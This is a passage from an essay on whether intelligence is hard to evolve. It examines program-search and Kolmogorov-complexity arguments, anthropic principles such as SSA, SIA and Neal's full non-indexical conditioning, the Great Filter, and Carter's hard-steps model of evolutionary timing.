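Palermo suggests that hill climbing, which makes small changes to something that works and keeps the improvements, could be that efficient if it doesn't have to find the best program. Baum explains that hill climbing tests each change in the context of everything else, so it shows which changes helped. He also thought that evolution had become better at searching over time. For instance, once there was a gene that in effect meant "build an eye here", mutations could rearrange whole organs instead of changing single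 letters of DNA.

Palermo doubts that the comparison with programs is exact. Evolution has no fixed set of data to reproduce, and it is unclear what the "best" organism would be, given that there are about 10^16 ants. Also, many different genomes could produce an intelligent animal, and brute force needs to find only one of them. Its odds therefore depend on the fraction of all possible genomes that would produce such an animal, which Baum's count doesn't give. Brute force would have had a good chance on Earth only if that fraction were at least about 1 in 10^35.

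Shulman and Bostrom note that Baum leaves out other planets. Including them helps a purely random search very little. If 10^23 planets each had 10^35 creatures, the total of 10^58 trials would be enough to find programs of only about 193 bits. But other planets matter a great deal if cumulative selection can account for every step towards intelligence except one. Suppose that this step needed 150 particular bits to be right at once, with no benefit from getting only some of them right, and that each creature was an independent attempt. The step would then succeed on about 1 planet in 14 billion, which is still trillions of the 10^23 planets. Their inhabitants would look back on a history made up almost entirely of cumulative selection. Baum has a good argument against the random assembly of a whole genome, but it doesn't rule out a history that also needed a few enormous strokes of luck.

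### Luck in the path

Chance can also affect the outcome when there are no gaps to jump. *Emergence, Construction, or Unlikely?* (2023) describes the history of life as full of "frozen accidents", chance events that became permanent. Suppose Dawkins's program rewarded resemblance to either of two phrases. The few letters that happened to match at the start would often determine which phrase it reached, even with selection working at full strength.

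Even if most paths lead away from intelligence, a deliberate search may easily find the few that reach it. *Emergence, Construction, or Unlikely?* considers this possibility for life, which might almost never start on its own but start readily in conditions that inventive beings designed. It also suggests that chance played its largest role when life began.

### How quickly would a first cell have to form?

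In *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, Endres (2025) asks whether chemistry on the young Earth could have accumulated information fast enough to make a first cell. He measures this information by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. A very short program can print a million zeros, so their K is small. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain nearly the whole record, and K is about a million bits.

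No general method can calculate K, but any working program gives an upper limit. Endres therefore starts from what biologists know about simple bacteria and from the size of existing software.

| Part of the cell | Basis of the estimate | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 500 genes of 1,000 base pairs, at 2 bits per pair | 10^6 |
| Structure | The variety of protein shapes in a minimal cell | 10^6 to 10^8 |
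| Dynamics | 140 megabytes of compressed code from a simulation of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* | 10^9 |

The total is about 10^9 bits. Endres allows 500 million years for the first cell to form, so chemistry had to gain about 2 bits a year.

Endres then estimates how much information the chemical soup contained. He assumes 100,000 to a million kinds of small molecule, each contributing 10 bits, for a total of 10^6 to 10^7 bits. A typical complex molecule lasts about a day, or 10^5 seconds. Dividing the larger total by this lifetime gives 100 bits a second, more than a billion times the rate needed. He infers that a cell could have formed in time even if chemistry had kept only about one part in 100 million of this information.

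The division by lifetime is hard to justify, because it makes molecules that decay faster look more useful. It implies that a soup whose molecules fell apart within a second would be about 100,000 times better for making a cell than one whose molecules lasted a day. The 100 bits a second seem to measure how fast the soup's molecules are replaced rather than how fast useful structure builds up. Endres includes an efficiency factor to allow for waste, but he calls it a "fudge factor" and has no measurement of it.

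So far the calculation has assumed steady progress. Endres also considers a random walk, in which gains and losses alternate. If I is the information needed, v the speed at which it changes and τ the typical time before the direction changes, the walk takes about

T′ = I² / (2v²τ)

He sets v at the minimum rate of 2 bits a year. If the direction changes about once a year, a cell takes 10^17 years to form, roughly ten million times the age of the universe. To finish within 500 million years, the process would have to keep one direction for about 250 million years at a time. Without such persistence, he writes, the emergence of life becomes "cosmologically implausible".

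That result depends on the choice of speed. The minimum rate is the slowest that would suffice without setbacks, so a process with setbacks that moves at this rate will take too long. Because v is squared, a faster process finishes much sooner. At Endres's own 100 bits a second, with a change of direction every second, the same formula gives about 1.6 million years. Around 6 bits a second would be fast enough to finish in 500 million years. Nobody has measured the speed, and depending on the value chosen, his inputs can make a first cell look easy or practically impossible.

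The target of 10^9 bits is doubtful as well. It comes from a simulation of a modern bacterium, which is itself the product of billions of years of selection, and Endres says the figure is almost certainly too high. Elsewhere he estimates that a network of 10,000 interacting components, enough for simple decision-making, would need only 10^5 to 10^6 bits, though this leaves out the physical structure. If something of that size could copy itself, selection could have taken over much earlier. He also discusses autocatalytic sets, which are groups of molecules that help one another form. In mathematical models, these sets appear quite suddenly once the variety of molecules is great enough, so a self-sustaining system need not depend on the single draw in Hoyle's argument.

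Endres regards ordinary chemistry as a viable explanation, but leaves open the speculation that another civilisation seeded the Earth. He sets aside the idea that life was a rare event bound to happen somewhere in a vast universe. He therefore calculates whether one planet had enough time to produce a cell, and does not estimate how many similar planets would.

### Does a short description make something likely?

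There is a way to turn Kolmogorov complexity into a probability. Imagine feeding a computer a random program, with each bit chosen by tossing a coin. The chance of getting a particular program of K bits is 2^−K. The algorithmic probability of an object, an idea due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is the total chance of getting any program that produces it:

P(object) = sum of 2^−(length of program), over all programs that produce the object

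Each program must mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. The shortest program contributes most to an object's total probability, which is therefore roughly 2^−K, where K is the length of that program in bits. An object with a K of 10 bits has a probability of around 1 in 1,000, and one with a K of 20 bits around 1 in a million.

Bilokon (2024), in *Evolution-Bootstrapped Simulation*, uses descriptive complexity to ask whether humans or neural networks, the systems of simple connected units behind most modern AI, would be more likely to evolve first. He presents the paper as a "lighthearted" thought experiment, to be taken with scepticism. A network repeats the same unit in layer after layer, so a few lines of code with a loop can specify its structure. He concludes that its complexity is negligible compared with a human's, though he gives no figures for either.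 He adds that networks wouldn't need computers, because chemical reactions and DNA can also carry out computations. He suggests that a naturally occurring strand of RNA might once have implemented a network, and that evolved networks might eventually have simulated evolution themselves.

Bilokon doesn't state the 2^−K formula, but his argument needs some such link between simplicity and likelihood. One obstacle is that K depends on the programming language, or reference machine. Switching between two languages changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates one into the other. Theorists often ignore the difference because this limit is the same however complex the object is, but it matters for probabilities, since a 1,000-bit translator can change 2^−K by a factor of about 10^301. A language could even have a one-word command for printing a human genome, and in that language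 people would be simpler than most networks. A physical argument would need the "language" of early chemistry, in which a loop that takes one line of Python might be very hard to express.

Bilokon also counts only the network's structure. A network's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and these are usually random before training. A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 1.6 trillion bits to store, while the human genome, by Palermo's count, takes at most 6 billion. The weights may have a much shorter description, because a program could reproduce them by repeating the training. That program is the shortest known description, but it would have to include the training data, which for a large language model is an enormous collection of human writing. The network that Bilokon counts as simple is untrained and can't hold a conversation.

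He does address training, arguing that it can resemble the way physical systems settle into low-energy states. That might explain how weights could adjust without an engineer, but not where a network in a pond would find training data comparable to a library.

K also doesn't measure how long a program takes to run. The physicist Steve Hsu (2009) writes in *Eric Baum*, a discussion of Baum's book, that "compressible does not imply tractable", since a compact theory of all physics probably wouldn't be much use for designing jet aircraft. Similarly, a short program that simulated the whole universe might eventually produce people, but we couldn't infer from its length how long that would take.

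Even with these problems solved, 2^−K would give only the chance of getting the right program in a single random draw. That is still random assembly, with bits in place of aircraft parts, and natural processes don't choose programs this way. The Earth has trillions of trees, despite their very long descriptions, because trees reproduce, while nobody expects to find a metre-wide sphere of solid gold in nature, even though its description is very short. Simplicity may still help evolution somewhat, since a mutation in a rule for repeating a body part can add many working parts at once. How much it helps depends on whether each addition benefits the organism, which K doesn't measure.

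Bilokon argues that networks can grow through working stages, since a single artificial neuron already computes something and so does each larger network built from it. This is a better argument than the one from short descriptions, because cumulative selection needs working intermediates. But a device that computes something doesn't necessarily help its owner survive. In one sense his question already has an answer, because natural neural networks evolved before humans, in the nervous systems of other animals, and existed for hundreds of millions of years before any reached human-level intelligence.

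## Does our own existence show that intelligence evolves easily?

Calculations about random assembly and cumulative selection don't show how often evolution gets from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence. We know that it happened once. The astronomer who found a civilisation on a random planet had strong evidence that intelligence was non-hard, but the planet's inhabitants kept their credence of 20% because they reasoned by the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Under its main rival, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they would have agreed with the astronomer. So whether our existence supports premise (2′) of the evolutionary argument, that intelligence was non-hard for evolution to produce, depends on which assumption we use.

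### God's Coin Toss

Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some chosen set, the observer class, and favour hypotheses that put a larger share of that class in your situation. SIA adds that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom apply it together with SSA and call the combination SIA. Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, link SSA to proportions and SIA to absolute numbers.

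A thought experiment called God's Coin Toss shows the difference. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates 10 people, and if tails, 1,000. Each person is alone in a numbered room and can't communicate with the others. You know all this, and then you discover that your room is one of the first 10. How did the coin land?

Under SSA, you start at even odds because, whichever way the coin fell, everyone in the class is in a room whose number they don't know. Learning your room number then changes the odds, because everyone is in rooms 1 to 10 after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails. The Bayes factor is 100 in favour of heads, so your credence in heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%.

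Under SIA, you multiply the probability of each result by the number of people whose situation you can't tell apart from your own. Before you learn your room number, there are 10 such people if the coin lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, so tails is 100 times as probable as heads. Once you know that you are in one of the first ten rooms, there are 10 either way, and the odds return to even.

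| | Credence in heads before seeing the number | Credence in heads after finding it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Both rows look odd. The SSA user ends up almost certain how a fair coin landed because her room has a low number. The SIA user is almost certain of tails before she learns anything except that she exists.

Shulman's slides make SIA look more natural with a radio lottery. The host tosses a coin and calls one random number from the telephone directory after heads, or 100 numbers after tails. Everyone agrees that if your phone rings, tails is 100 times more probable than heads. But you were in the directory before the toss and would probably have received no call. Critics of SIA can reply that there is no similar pool of people waiting to be created.

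### The two rules applied to evolution

Under SSA, our existence doesn't help us tell whether intelligence is hard to evolve if two conditions hold. The observer class must contain only evolved intelligent beings, as in the inhabitants' calculation, and both hypotheses must make it likely that somebody exists. If the universe had only the roughly 10^23 planets in its visible part, and intelligence evolved on 1 in 10^40 of them, the chance that anyone exists would be 1 in 10^17. Our existence would then be strong evidence against that rate. In a sufficiently large universe, somebody would probably exist even at that rate, so our existence would not be evidence against it. Nobody knows how far the universe extends beyond what we can see.

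Under SIA, the number of civilisations matters even when at least one is certain to exist. With the milder pair of hypotheses, 1,000 life-bearing planets have 500 civilisations if intelligence is non-hard and one if it is hard. The inhabitants therefore get the same Bayes factor as the astronomer, 500.

In the original pair of hypotheses, hard intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life, so SIA multiplies the odds for non-hard intelligence by up to 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would overwhelm almost any evidence. Even if all the evidence from biology made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable than non-hard, an SIA user should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard. In his slides, Shulman calls this "almost an a priori argument", since we could have reached the conclusion without examining any fossils.

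### A late start and an empty sky

SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers have evidence like ours, including evidence that they appeared about 4.5 billion years after their planet formed. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more civilisations but fewer late ones like ours. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that SIA might favour an intermediate difficulty, with intelligence typically taking several billion years to evolve, over the easiest possible evolution.

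We also see no aliens. If intelligent species were common, one might have colonised the Earth before humans evolved, or at least made itself visible. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that spreads across the universe. They include self-copying molecules, simple and complex cells, sex, multicellular life and tool-using animals with big brains. The eighth is "where we are now", and the ninth is an explosion of colonisation. Nobody seems to have completed all nine, so Hanson infers that at least one step is very improbable. He calls the combined obstacle the Great Filter.

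Hanson's argument makes past and future steps compete. He counts about a billion trillion (10^21) stars in the part of the universe whose past we can see. To explain why we see no colonisers, the expected number should be no more than about one:

10^21 × P(a star reaches our stage) × P(colonisation, given our stage) ≲ 1

If one star in 1,000 reached our stage, the chance of getting from here to colonisation could be at most about 1 in 10^18. If only one star in 10^21 did, colonisation could be easy. So Hanson thinks that the easier it was for life to get this far, the bleaker our future probably is. He assumes that some civilisations able to colonise space would do so, and that we could see the results. He defends the first assumption by pointing out that only a few members of a species have to want to colonise. He defends the second by arguing that colonists would visibly change the places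 they settled, for example by surrounding a star with enough solar collectors to alter its appearance.

Katja Grace argued in a post, *SIA doomsday*, that under SIA most of the filter probably lies ahead of us. Her model has three equally probable worlds, each with three planets and three stages of development, and we are at the middle stage. A filter stops two of the planets in every world, but the point at which it stops them differs from world to world.

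| Position of the filter | Planets reaching stages 1, 2 and 3 | Total across stages | Number at our stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 3 |

If we weight the worlds by their total populations, the odds are 3:5:7. Given that we are at stage 2, they become 1:1:3, so the probability that the filter is ahead rises from a third to 60%. With a million planets instead of three, it would be almost 100%.

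SSA gives a weaker result with the same figures. If the observer class includes all three stages, the shares at our stage are 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7, and the probability of a filter ahead is about 45%. If the class includes only stage 2, the probability stays at a third. Grace (2010) found in her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, that all three principles she examined imply a higher risk of human extinction than we would otherwise expect, though SSA gives different results for some values of the model's parameters.

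A filter ahead of us would help the evolutionary argument, since it would explain why we see no alien civilizations without making intelligence rare. Shulman and Bostrom consider someone who starts with a credence of only 0.1% in such explanations, for example that interstellar travel is impossible. SIA would raise that credence enough to displace explanations on which advanced life is extremely rare. But they also report Grace's point that AI might be better than its makers at overcoming the barriers to interstellar travel, so under SIA the absence of visible aliens should lower our credence in AI powerful enough to do that. SIA would then support the premise that intelligence evolves easily while lowering our credence in the most capable AI.

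### If most observers like us are simulated

All of this assumes that we are looking at a real, empty galaxy, which Bostrom's simulation argument casts doubt on. If simulated brains can be conscious, and advanced civilisations run enough simulations, then simulated people with our experiences could vastly outnumber people on real planets. Without SIA, someone who doubts these assumptions can also doubt that we are simulated. But SIA turns even a small credence that such simulations exist into near-certainty, because they would contain so many observers like us. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* uses this to reply to Grace that SIA may favour a simulated history over a filter ahead of us.

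If simulations contain most of the observers like us, the number of such observers depends mainly on how much of the universe's material is turned into computers. If one civilisation per galaxy is enough to take over nearly all of that material, a million per galaxy couldn't run many more simulations, so SIA would give little reason to prefer the higher number. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude harder to evolve than once per solar system, but not so hard that most of the resources for creating observers go unused. SIA would still weigh overwhelmingly against odds as low as 1 in 10^1000.

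### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives a version in which two cosmological theories are equally plausible on ordinary evidence. The first predicts about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe, and the second about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first is a trillion times more probable. When physicists run an experiment that contradicts it, she replies that they probably made a mistake, because the chance of a mistake is much greater than one in a trillion.

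Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, replies that disagreements about how densely observers populate a universe of agreed size should be treated separately from disagreements about the size itself. He defends the philosopher in the first kind of case, using a 1983 theory by L. S. Marochnik on which Earth-like planets form only in a narrow band of the galaxy. Suppose that the band contains 1% of the stars, and that this theory starts at even odds with a rival on which such planets form everywhere.

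An SIA user first lowers the odds on Marochnik's theory from even to 1 to 100, because the theory predicts a hundredth as many observers. If astronomers then find that the Sun is in the band, the odds rise by a factor of 100 and are even again. An SSA user whose class is all intelligent beings starts at even odds and ends at 100 to 1 in favour of the theory. Neal thinks the SIA user is right, and compares the case to finding a species of fish in a nearby acidic lake. The find doesn't show whether the fish lives only in acidic lakes, and we would have to look in another kind of lake to learn that.

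He tests this by imagining that a few intelligent beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. The ones in the Sun discover humans and share all our data. Because these beings would have existed anyway, the presence of people near their star is ordinary evidence for them, and it lowers the odds of Marochnik's theory by a factor of 100. Learning that the Sun is in the band cancels this, so they reach the same even odds as the SIA user. An SSA user whose observer class includes only planet-dwellers disagrees with them, although they have the same information. She can restore agreement by adding the star-beings to her class, but then her verdict on where planets form depends on how many beings live in stars, which seems irrelevant.

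The hypotheses that intelligence is hard and that it is not hard predict different densities of observers, so Neal's defence applies to them. Star-beings who found a civilisation on a nearby planet with life would be in the astronomer's position, and their Bayes factor would be 500. The defence depends on the principle that we should agree with companions who don't exist. An SSA user may answer that our situation is different from theirs because we could not have found our planet empty.

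Neal has no similar defence for theories about the size of the universe. If one theory predicts 10^24 galaxies and another 10^12, SIA favours the larger universe by a factor of a trillion, and the star-beings would find this as unreasonable as we do. The physicist Ken Olum proposed giving larger universes proportionately lower priors, which cancels the effect, but Neal finds this contrived. He argues that we have no sound basis for priors about the shape and size of the universe, so our intuitions about such cases are a weak reason to reject SIA.

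### Choosing the observer class

The main objection to SSA is that its results depend on the choice of observer class, which seems arbitrary. The claim that our existence is uninformative depends on counting only evolved intelligent beings. Suppose we also count simpler animals, that every life-bearing planet has 1,000 of them, and that planets with human-level intelligence also have 1,000 intelligent beings. If intelligence evolves on half of life-bearing planets, a third of all observers are intelligent. If it evolves on 1 in 1,000, only about one observer in 1,000 is. Finding that we are intelligent then favours the non-hard hypothesis by a factor of about 330, which raises a 20% credence to nearly 99%. An SSA user can therefore get close to the astronomer's result by including animals such as crows in the observer class.

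Bostrom compares the choice of observer class to the choice of a prior, which many statisticians accept as partly subjective. Neal objects that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas an observer class has no connection with factual beliefs and at most reflects an ethical judgement. His objection seems right here, because whether crows deserve to count as observers shouldn't affect our estimate of how easily intelligence evolves.

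SIA avoids the problem because the size of the class cancels out. Let C be the number of observers in the class on some hypothesis and D the number whose evidence matches yours. SSA gives a likelihood of D/C, SIA multiplies the prior by C, and the product is

C × (D/C) = D

Under SIA, the choice of reference class doesn't matter, as long as the class includes everyone who could have had your evidence. This is an advantage over SSA, but SIA still faces the presumptuous philosopher objection.

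### Doing without both assumptions

Neal proposes dropping SSA and SIA and using only the ordinary rule that you should take all your evidence into account. That evidence includes every memory you have, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but Neal leaves out "indexical" information, about which person in the universe is you. You then ask how probable it is, on each hypothesis, that somebody with exactly your memories exists. Neal calls this full non-indexical conditioning.

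Suppose N planets have life, and each planet with human-level intelligence has a tiny chance, ε, of producing someone with exactly your memories. If intelligence evolves on half the planets, the probability that such a person exists is about 0.5Nε. If it evolves on 1 in 1,000, the probability is about 0.001Nε, so the Bayes factor is again 500. In a universe that isn't too large, this method gives the same answers as SIA but doesn't need an observer class or a special rule about existence.

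It therefore inherits the presumptuous philosopher, but Neal shows that the empty sky can weaken the effect. Let p be the probability that someone with your memories evolves if no other species interferes. Whatever makes your existence more probable also makes other intelligent species more probable, and one of them might have colonised the Earth first. Let V measure how much opportunity there was for others to arise where they could affect us, and f how likely they were to do so. The expected number of interfering species is then fpV, and

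P(someone with your memories exists) = p × e^(−fpV)

This probability rises with p until fpV = 1 and then falls, so we should expect about one interfering species. Neal concludes that having seen none is not very surprising.

He then asks what our existence implies about one particular step, such as the evolution of multicellular life from single cells. In his example, the average estimate of the step's probability is 0.111 before taking our existence into account. Taking it into account raises the estimate to 0.137 if other species could never interfere, but leaves it at 0.111 if V is 10 on his scale. Many factors could have made our existence more probable, and because their total effect is limited, we have little reason to credit this one. The example uses fairly narrow ranges of uncertainty, so it can't be used to defend hypotheses as extreme as 1 in 10^1000. But it shows that someone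 who rejects hard intelligence on these grounds may still learn almost nothing about whether a given step was easy.

### Infinite universes

Many cosmologists think the universe may be infinite, which is a problem for both SIA and Neal's method. Shulman and Bostrom note that if we give any positive prior probability to there being infinitely many observers like us, SIA raises it to 1, and no astronomical observation could then lower it. Defenders can say that this reflects our poor grasp of infinity and not a fault in SIA, but they still need a way to compare hypotheses that both predict infinitely many observers.

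Neal's method runs into trouble in an infinite universe, because someone with your memories would almost certainly exist even if intelligence evolved on only 1 planet in 10^1000. The evidence would be certain on both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor would fall from 10^1000 to 1. Neal replies that duplicates of you require an extraordinarily large universe. He estimates that brains allow roughly 10^30,000,000,000 different sets of memories, while the visible universe can't have contained more than about 10^42 observers even on generous assumptions. He advises ignoring infinity for now, as everyone does in daily life. But then his answer about how easily intelligence evolves on planets like ours depends on whether exact copies of us exist unimaginably far away, which is as strange as making it depend on crows.

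### Can an observation be evidence if we couldn't have observed anything else?

The argument that our existence is uninformative rests on the idea that we could not have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie showed that this idea can mislead us. In his *Universes* (1989), fifty expert marksmen line up to execute you, fire, and all miss. Leslie thought you should still look for an explanation, even though you wouldn't be alive to think about it if they had hit you. Suppose that a marksman who aims to kill misses one time in ten. Fifty accidental misses then have a probability of 1 in 10^50, so even if you first thought it a million to one against that the squad meant to spare you, you should now be practically certain that it meant to.

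An SSA user can accept this because you were alive before the shots, so the observer class can include prisoners awaiting execution, few of whom would survive if squads aimed to kill. By contrast, no one was waiting on the early Earth to see whether humans would evolve. But suppose the squad had fired at your mother a year before you were born. You could still reasonably infer that they meant to miss, although you had not been waiting for anything. The SSA user now has to include your mother in the class, so the answer again depends on including observers who would have existed anyway, like Neal's star-beings.

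Ian Hacking warned against a different mistake in *The Inverse Gambler's Fallacy* (1987). A gambler walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six and concludes that the dice have probably been rolled many times that evening. This is a fallacy, because the chance that this particular roll would be a double six is 1 in 36 however many others there were. Hacking was criticizing the argument that there must be many universes because ours is suitable for life. Similarly, it would be a mistake to argue that there must be a huge number of planets because intelligence evolved on ours against long odds. The fluke objection to the evolutionary argument doesn't depend on that inference, since astronomers have other reasons to believe that there are many planets.

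Leslie replied in 1988 that the gambler would be right if he could enter the room only after a double six. Roger White defended Hacking in *Fine-Tuning and Multiple Universes* (2000), arguing that we should use our most specific evidence. The existence of many universes makes it more probable that *some* universe permits life, but not that *this* one does. In one of White's examples, each of an unknown number of sleepers has a partner who rolls two dice and wakes her only after a double six. A sleeper who wakes learns nothing about how many others there are. If she were the only sleeper and any of the rollers could wake her, she would learn something about the number of rollers. White argued that our case is not like this, because we were never spirits waiting for any universe that could accommodate us.

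In *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* (2009), Darren Bradley answered White that we also have to consider the procedure that selected the universe we observe. Nobody could observe a universe without life. Bradley argued that once we allow for this, the evidence for many universes remains.

An example with two photographers illustrates what this disagreement means for evolution. One visits one planet chosen at random, and the other searches every planet and photographs a civilisation if one exists. Both return with a picture of a civilisation.

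| How we treat our evidence | Does it favour more planets? | Does it favour a higher rate of intelligence per planet? |
|---|---|---|
| One planet, chosen in advance | No | Yes |
| A search of all planets | Yes, until success somewhere is nearly certain | Yes, until success somewhere is nearly certain |
| SIA | Yes | Yes |

White insists that we consider this universe in particular, which corresponds to the photographer who visits one planet. If we apply his rule to the Earth, the Bayes factor for non-hard intelligence is 500, as it was for the astronomer. White was defending an argument against reading too much into our existence, but his rule supports the view that human evolution is a sign that intelligence evolves easily. SSA with evolved observers as the reference class corresponds to the search. In a large universe, the search would succeed whether or not intelligence is hard to evolve,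 so the picture doesn't help us choose between the two hypotheses.

Our situation differs somewhat from both photographers'. Nobody chose the Earth before we evolved or searched the universe for us. "This planet" refers to the Earth only because we are here to use the phrase. Leslie's firing squad shows that a guaranteed observation can be evidence, but it doesn't show that ours is, because someone could have named the prisoner before the shots.

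### Conclusions that don't depend on the rule

Some researchers calculate under several rules instead of choosing one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, for example, models civilisations that expand at close to the speed of light and uses SIA, SSA and an approach based on decision theory. A few conclusions about the evolution of intelligence hold whichever rule is right.

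Our existence alone is never evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. The Bayes factor in favor of its not being hard is 1 under SSA with the narrow reference class, about 330 if the class includes animals, and 500 or more under SIA, or under Neal's method if the universe is finite. So someone who thinks we are a fluke can say that our existence proves nothing, but needs other evidence to show that intelligence is rare. Under all the rules, our existence is also evidence against intelligence evolving at a rate so low that the universe would probably contain nobody.

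SSA, SIA and Neal's method also treat evidence from features of the Earth that observers did not need alike. In the echolocation example, SIA and Neal's method give the same Bayes factor of 100 as SSA, provided that both hypotheses predict equally many planets with observers like us. The dates of events in our planet's past and the abilities of animals outside our own ancestry can provide similar evidence. Such evidence hardly matters to an SIA user who has already multiplied the odds by 10^1000. But for the inhabitants who stayed at 20%, a Bayes factor of 100 in favour of non-hard intelligence would raise their credence to 96%.

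## What does our late arrival on Earth suggest?

The date of our arrival is one piece of evidence of this kind. Observers will always find that they evolved before their planet became uninhabitable, but they needn't have evolved late, as we seem to have done. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from our lateness that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

### Carter's three times

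Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared three lengths of time:

- the expected time, which is how long a scientific civilisation would take to evolve, on average, if its planet stayed habitable indefinitely
- the time it took on Earth, which he put at about 4 billion years
- the habitable window, which he took to be the period in which the Sun burns hydrogen steadily, about 10 billion years.

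The last two differ by a factor of only about two. Carter thought this needed explaining, because the speed of evolution doesn't directly depend on how fast the Sun uses up its fuel. Biologists can't calculate the expected time, so he asked what we should observe if it were much shorter than the window, about equal to it, or much longer.

If intelligence typically took much less time to evolve, we should have appeared early. Suppose that intelligence has the same chance of appearing each year and takes 100 million years on average. The chance that it still hasn't appeared after 4 billion years is then e^−40, or about 4 in a billion billion. Carter could think of no reason for such a long delay, so he rejected this case.

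If the expected time were about equal to the window, our date of arrival would be unsurprising. But a match would be a coincidence, because each time could have had almost any value. Carter set this case aside as implausible unless strong evidence ruled out the other two.

In the remaining case, the window closes on almost every planet before intelligence evolves. Intelligence does evolve in time on rare planets, but evolving in the first small fraction of the window would take even more luck. The inhabitants of those planets should therefore find, as we do, that evolution took a good part of the window. Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are probably "exceedingly rare".

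Our late arrival supports only part of this conclusion. It is evidence against fast evolution, but the preference for extremely slow evolution comes from the prior. Suppose we spread our credence evenly on a logarithmic scale over expected times from a million years to 10^20 years. That range covers 14 factors of ten, of which three are below a billion years, one is between 1 and 10 billion, and ten are above that. Our late arrival nearly eliminates the lowest three. But it is about equally probable whether the expected time is 5 billion years or 10^20, so it hardly changes the balance among the other eleven. This leaves a credence of about 10/11, or 91%, that the expected time is longer than the window. If our prior had stopped at 10^12 years, the figure would be only 2/3.

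Carter's reasoning also fits SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, better than it fits SIA. Someone using SIA would favour the coincidence he set aside, because it implies far more civilisations than a very long expected time for intelligence to evolve does.

### Steps that are against the odds

Carter then asked how many improbable events our evolution required. He estimated that strong selection aimed steadily at the present outcome could have produced us tens of thousands of times faster. But selection is not aimed at any outcome, and conditions keep changing, so he treated each essential change as a random event with a fixed chance each year. That chance should be high for eyes, because even a crude light detector is useful almost everywhere. It should be lower for wings, because half-developed ones are usually a burden. Freely turning wheels seem never to have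 evolved.

A hard step is a change that intelligence requires but that is expected to take longer than the habitable window. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compared it to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with a dozen. The model leaves out easy steps because they almost certainly happen in time.

If a step has an expected waiting time τ, the chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−t/τ). When t is much shorter than τ, this is very close to t/τ. For n independent hard steps that can happen in any order, the chances multiply:

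P(all n steps by time t) ≈ (t/τ₁) × (t/τ₂) × … × (t/τₙ)

If the steps have to happen in a particular order, we divide by n!, the number of possible orders. Either way, the chance grows as t^n. Now consider only the planets that complete all the steps within their window, T. To find the share of them that had finished by time t, we divide the expression for t by the same expression for T:

P(finished by t, given success within T) = (t/T)^n

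The timing of success within the window depends on the number of hard steps but not on their expected waiting times. If there is one hard step, success is equally likely at any moment in the window, but if there are five, half of all successes come in the last 13% of it.

The average time left over follows from the same reasoning. On successful planets, the dates of the n hard steps are spread like n random points on a line of length T. These points divide the line into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, and the last gap is the time between the final step and the end of the window. So the average time left over is

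T/(n + 1)

and successful planets finish, on average, at nT/(n + 1). The steps should also be roughly evenly spaced, with gaps about as long as the time remaining. This is only a loose prediction, because, as Carter noted, the dates of the steps typically vary by at least as much as the average gap.

The chance that a random planet produces intelligence does depend on the waiting times, and long enough waits can make it arbitrarily low. Carter pointed out that a single step with an expected wait ten billion times as long as the window would probably make us the only civilisation in our galaxy.

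### Picking locks against the clock

*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) illustrates the model with a person who has an hour to pick five locks in sequence by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick. Almost everyone who tries will fail, and we hear only about the successes. The LessWrong page *great filter* quotes Hanson's average times for the successful attempts.

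| | Expected time without a limit (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Lock 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Lock 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Lock 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Lock 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| Lock 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take about their usual times. The fourth and fifth locks take equally long, although one is ten times harder than the other, and the average time left at the end is also the same.

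A single lock shows why. If it takes 10 hours to open on average, about 9.5% of people open it within an hour, and their average time is 29.5 minutes. If it takes a million years on average, only about one person in 9 billion opens it within an hour, and the average time for those who succeed is 30 minutes. Making the lock harder therefore makes success within the hour much rarer but barely changes the average time of those who succeed.

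We know of one planet where intelligence evolved, but not how many others it failed to evolve on. Even if we knew which evolutionary steps were hard, their dates wouldn't show whether a given step succeeds on one planet in ten or one in 10^1000. For the same reason, the early appearance of life on Earth doesn't prove that life starts easily. Hanson argued that the origin of life could have been a hard step that had to happen early to leave enough time for the others.

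### How much time does the Earth have left?

The model gives an estimate of the number of hard steps if we know how much of the window remains. Suppose that the time left, L, equals its average, T/(n + 1). The window T is the time elapsed plus L, so

n = time elapsed / L

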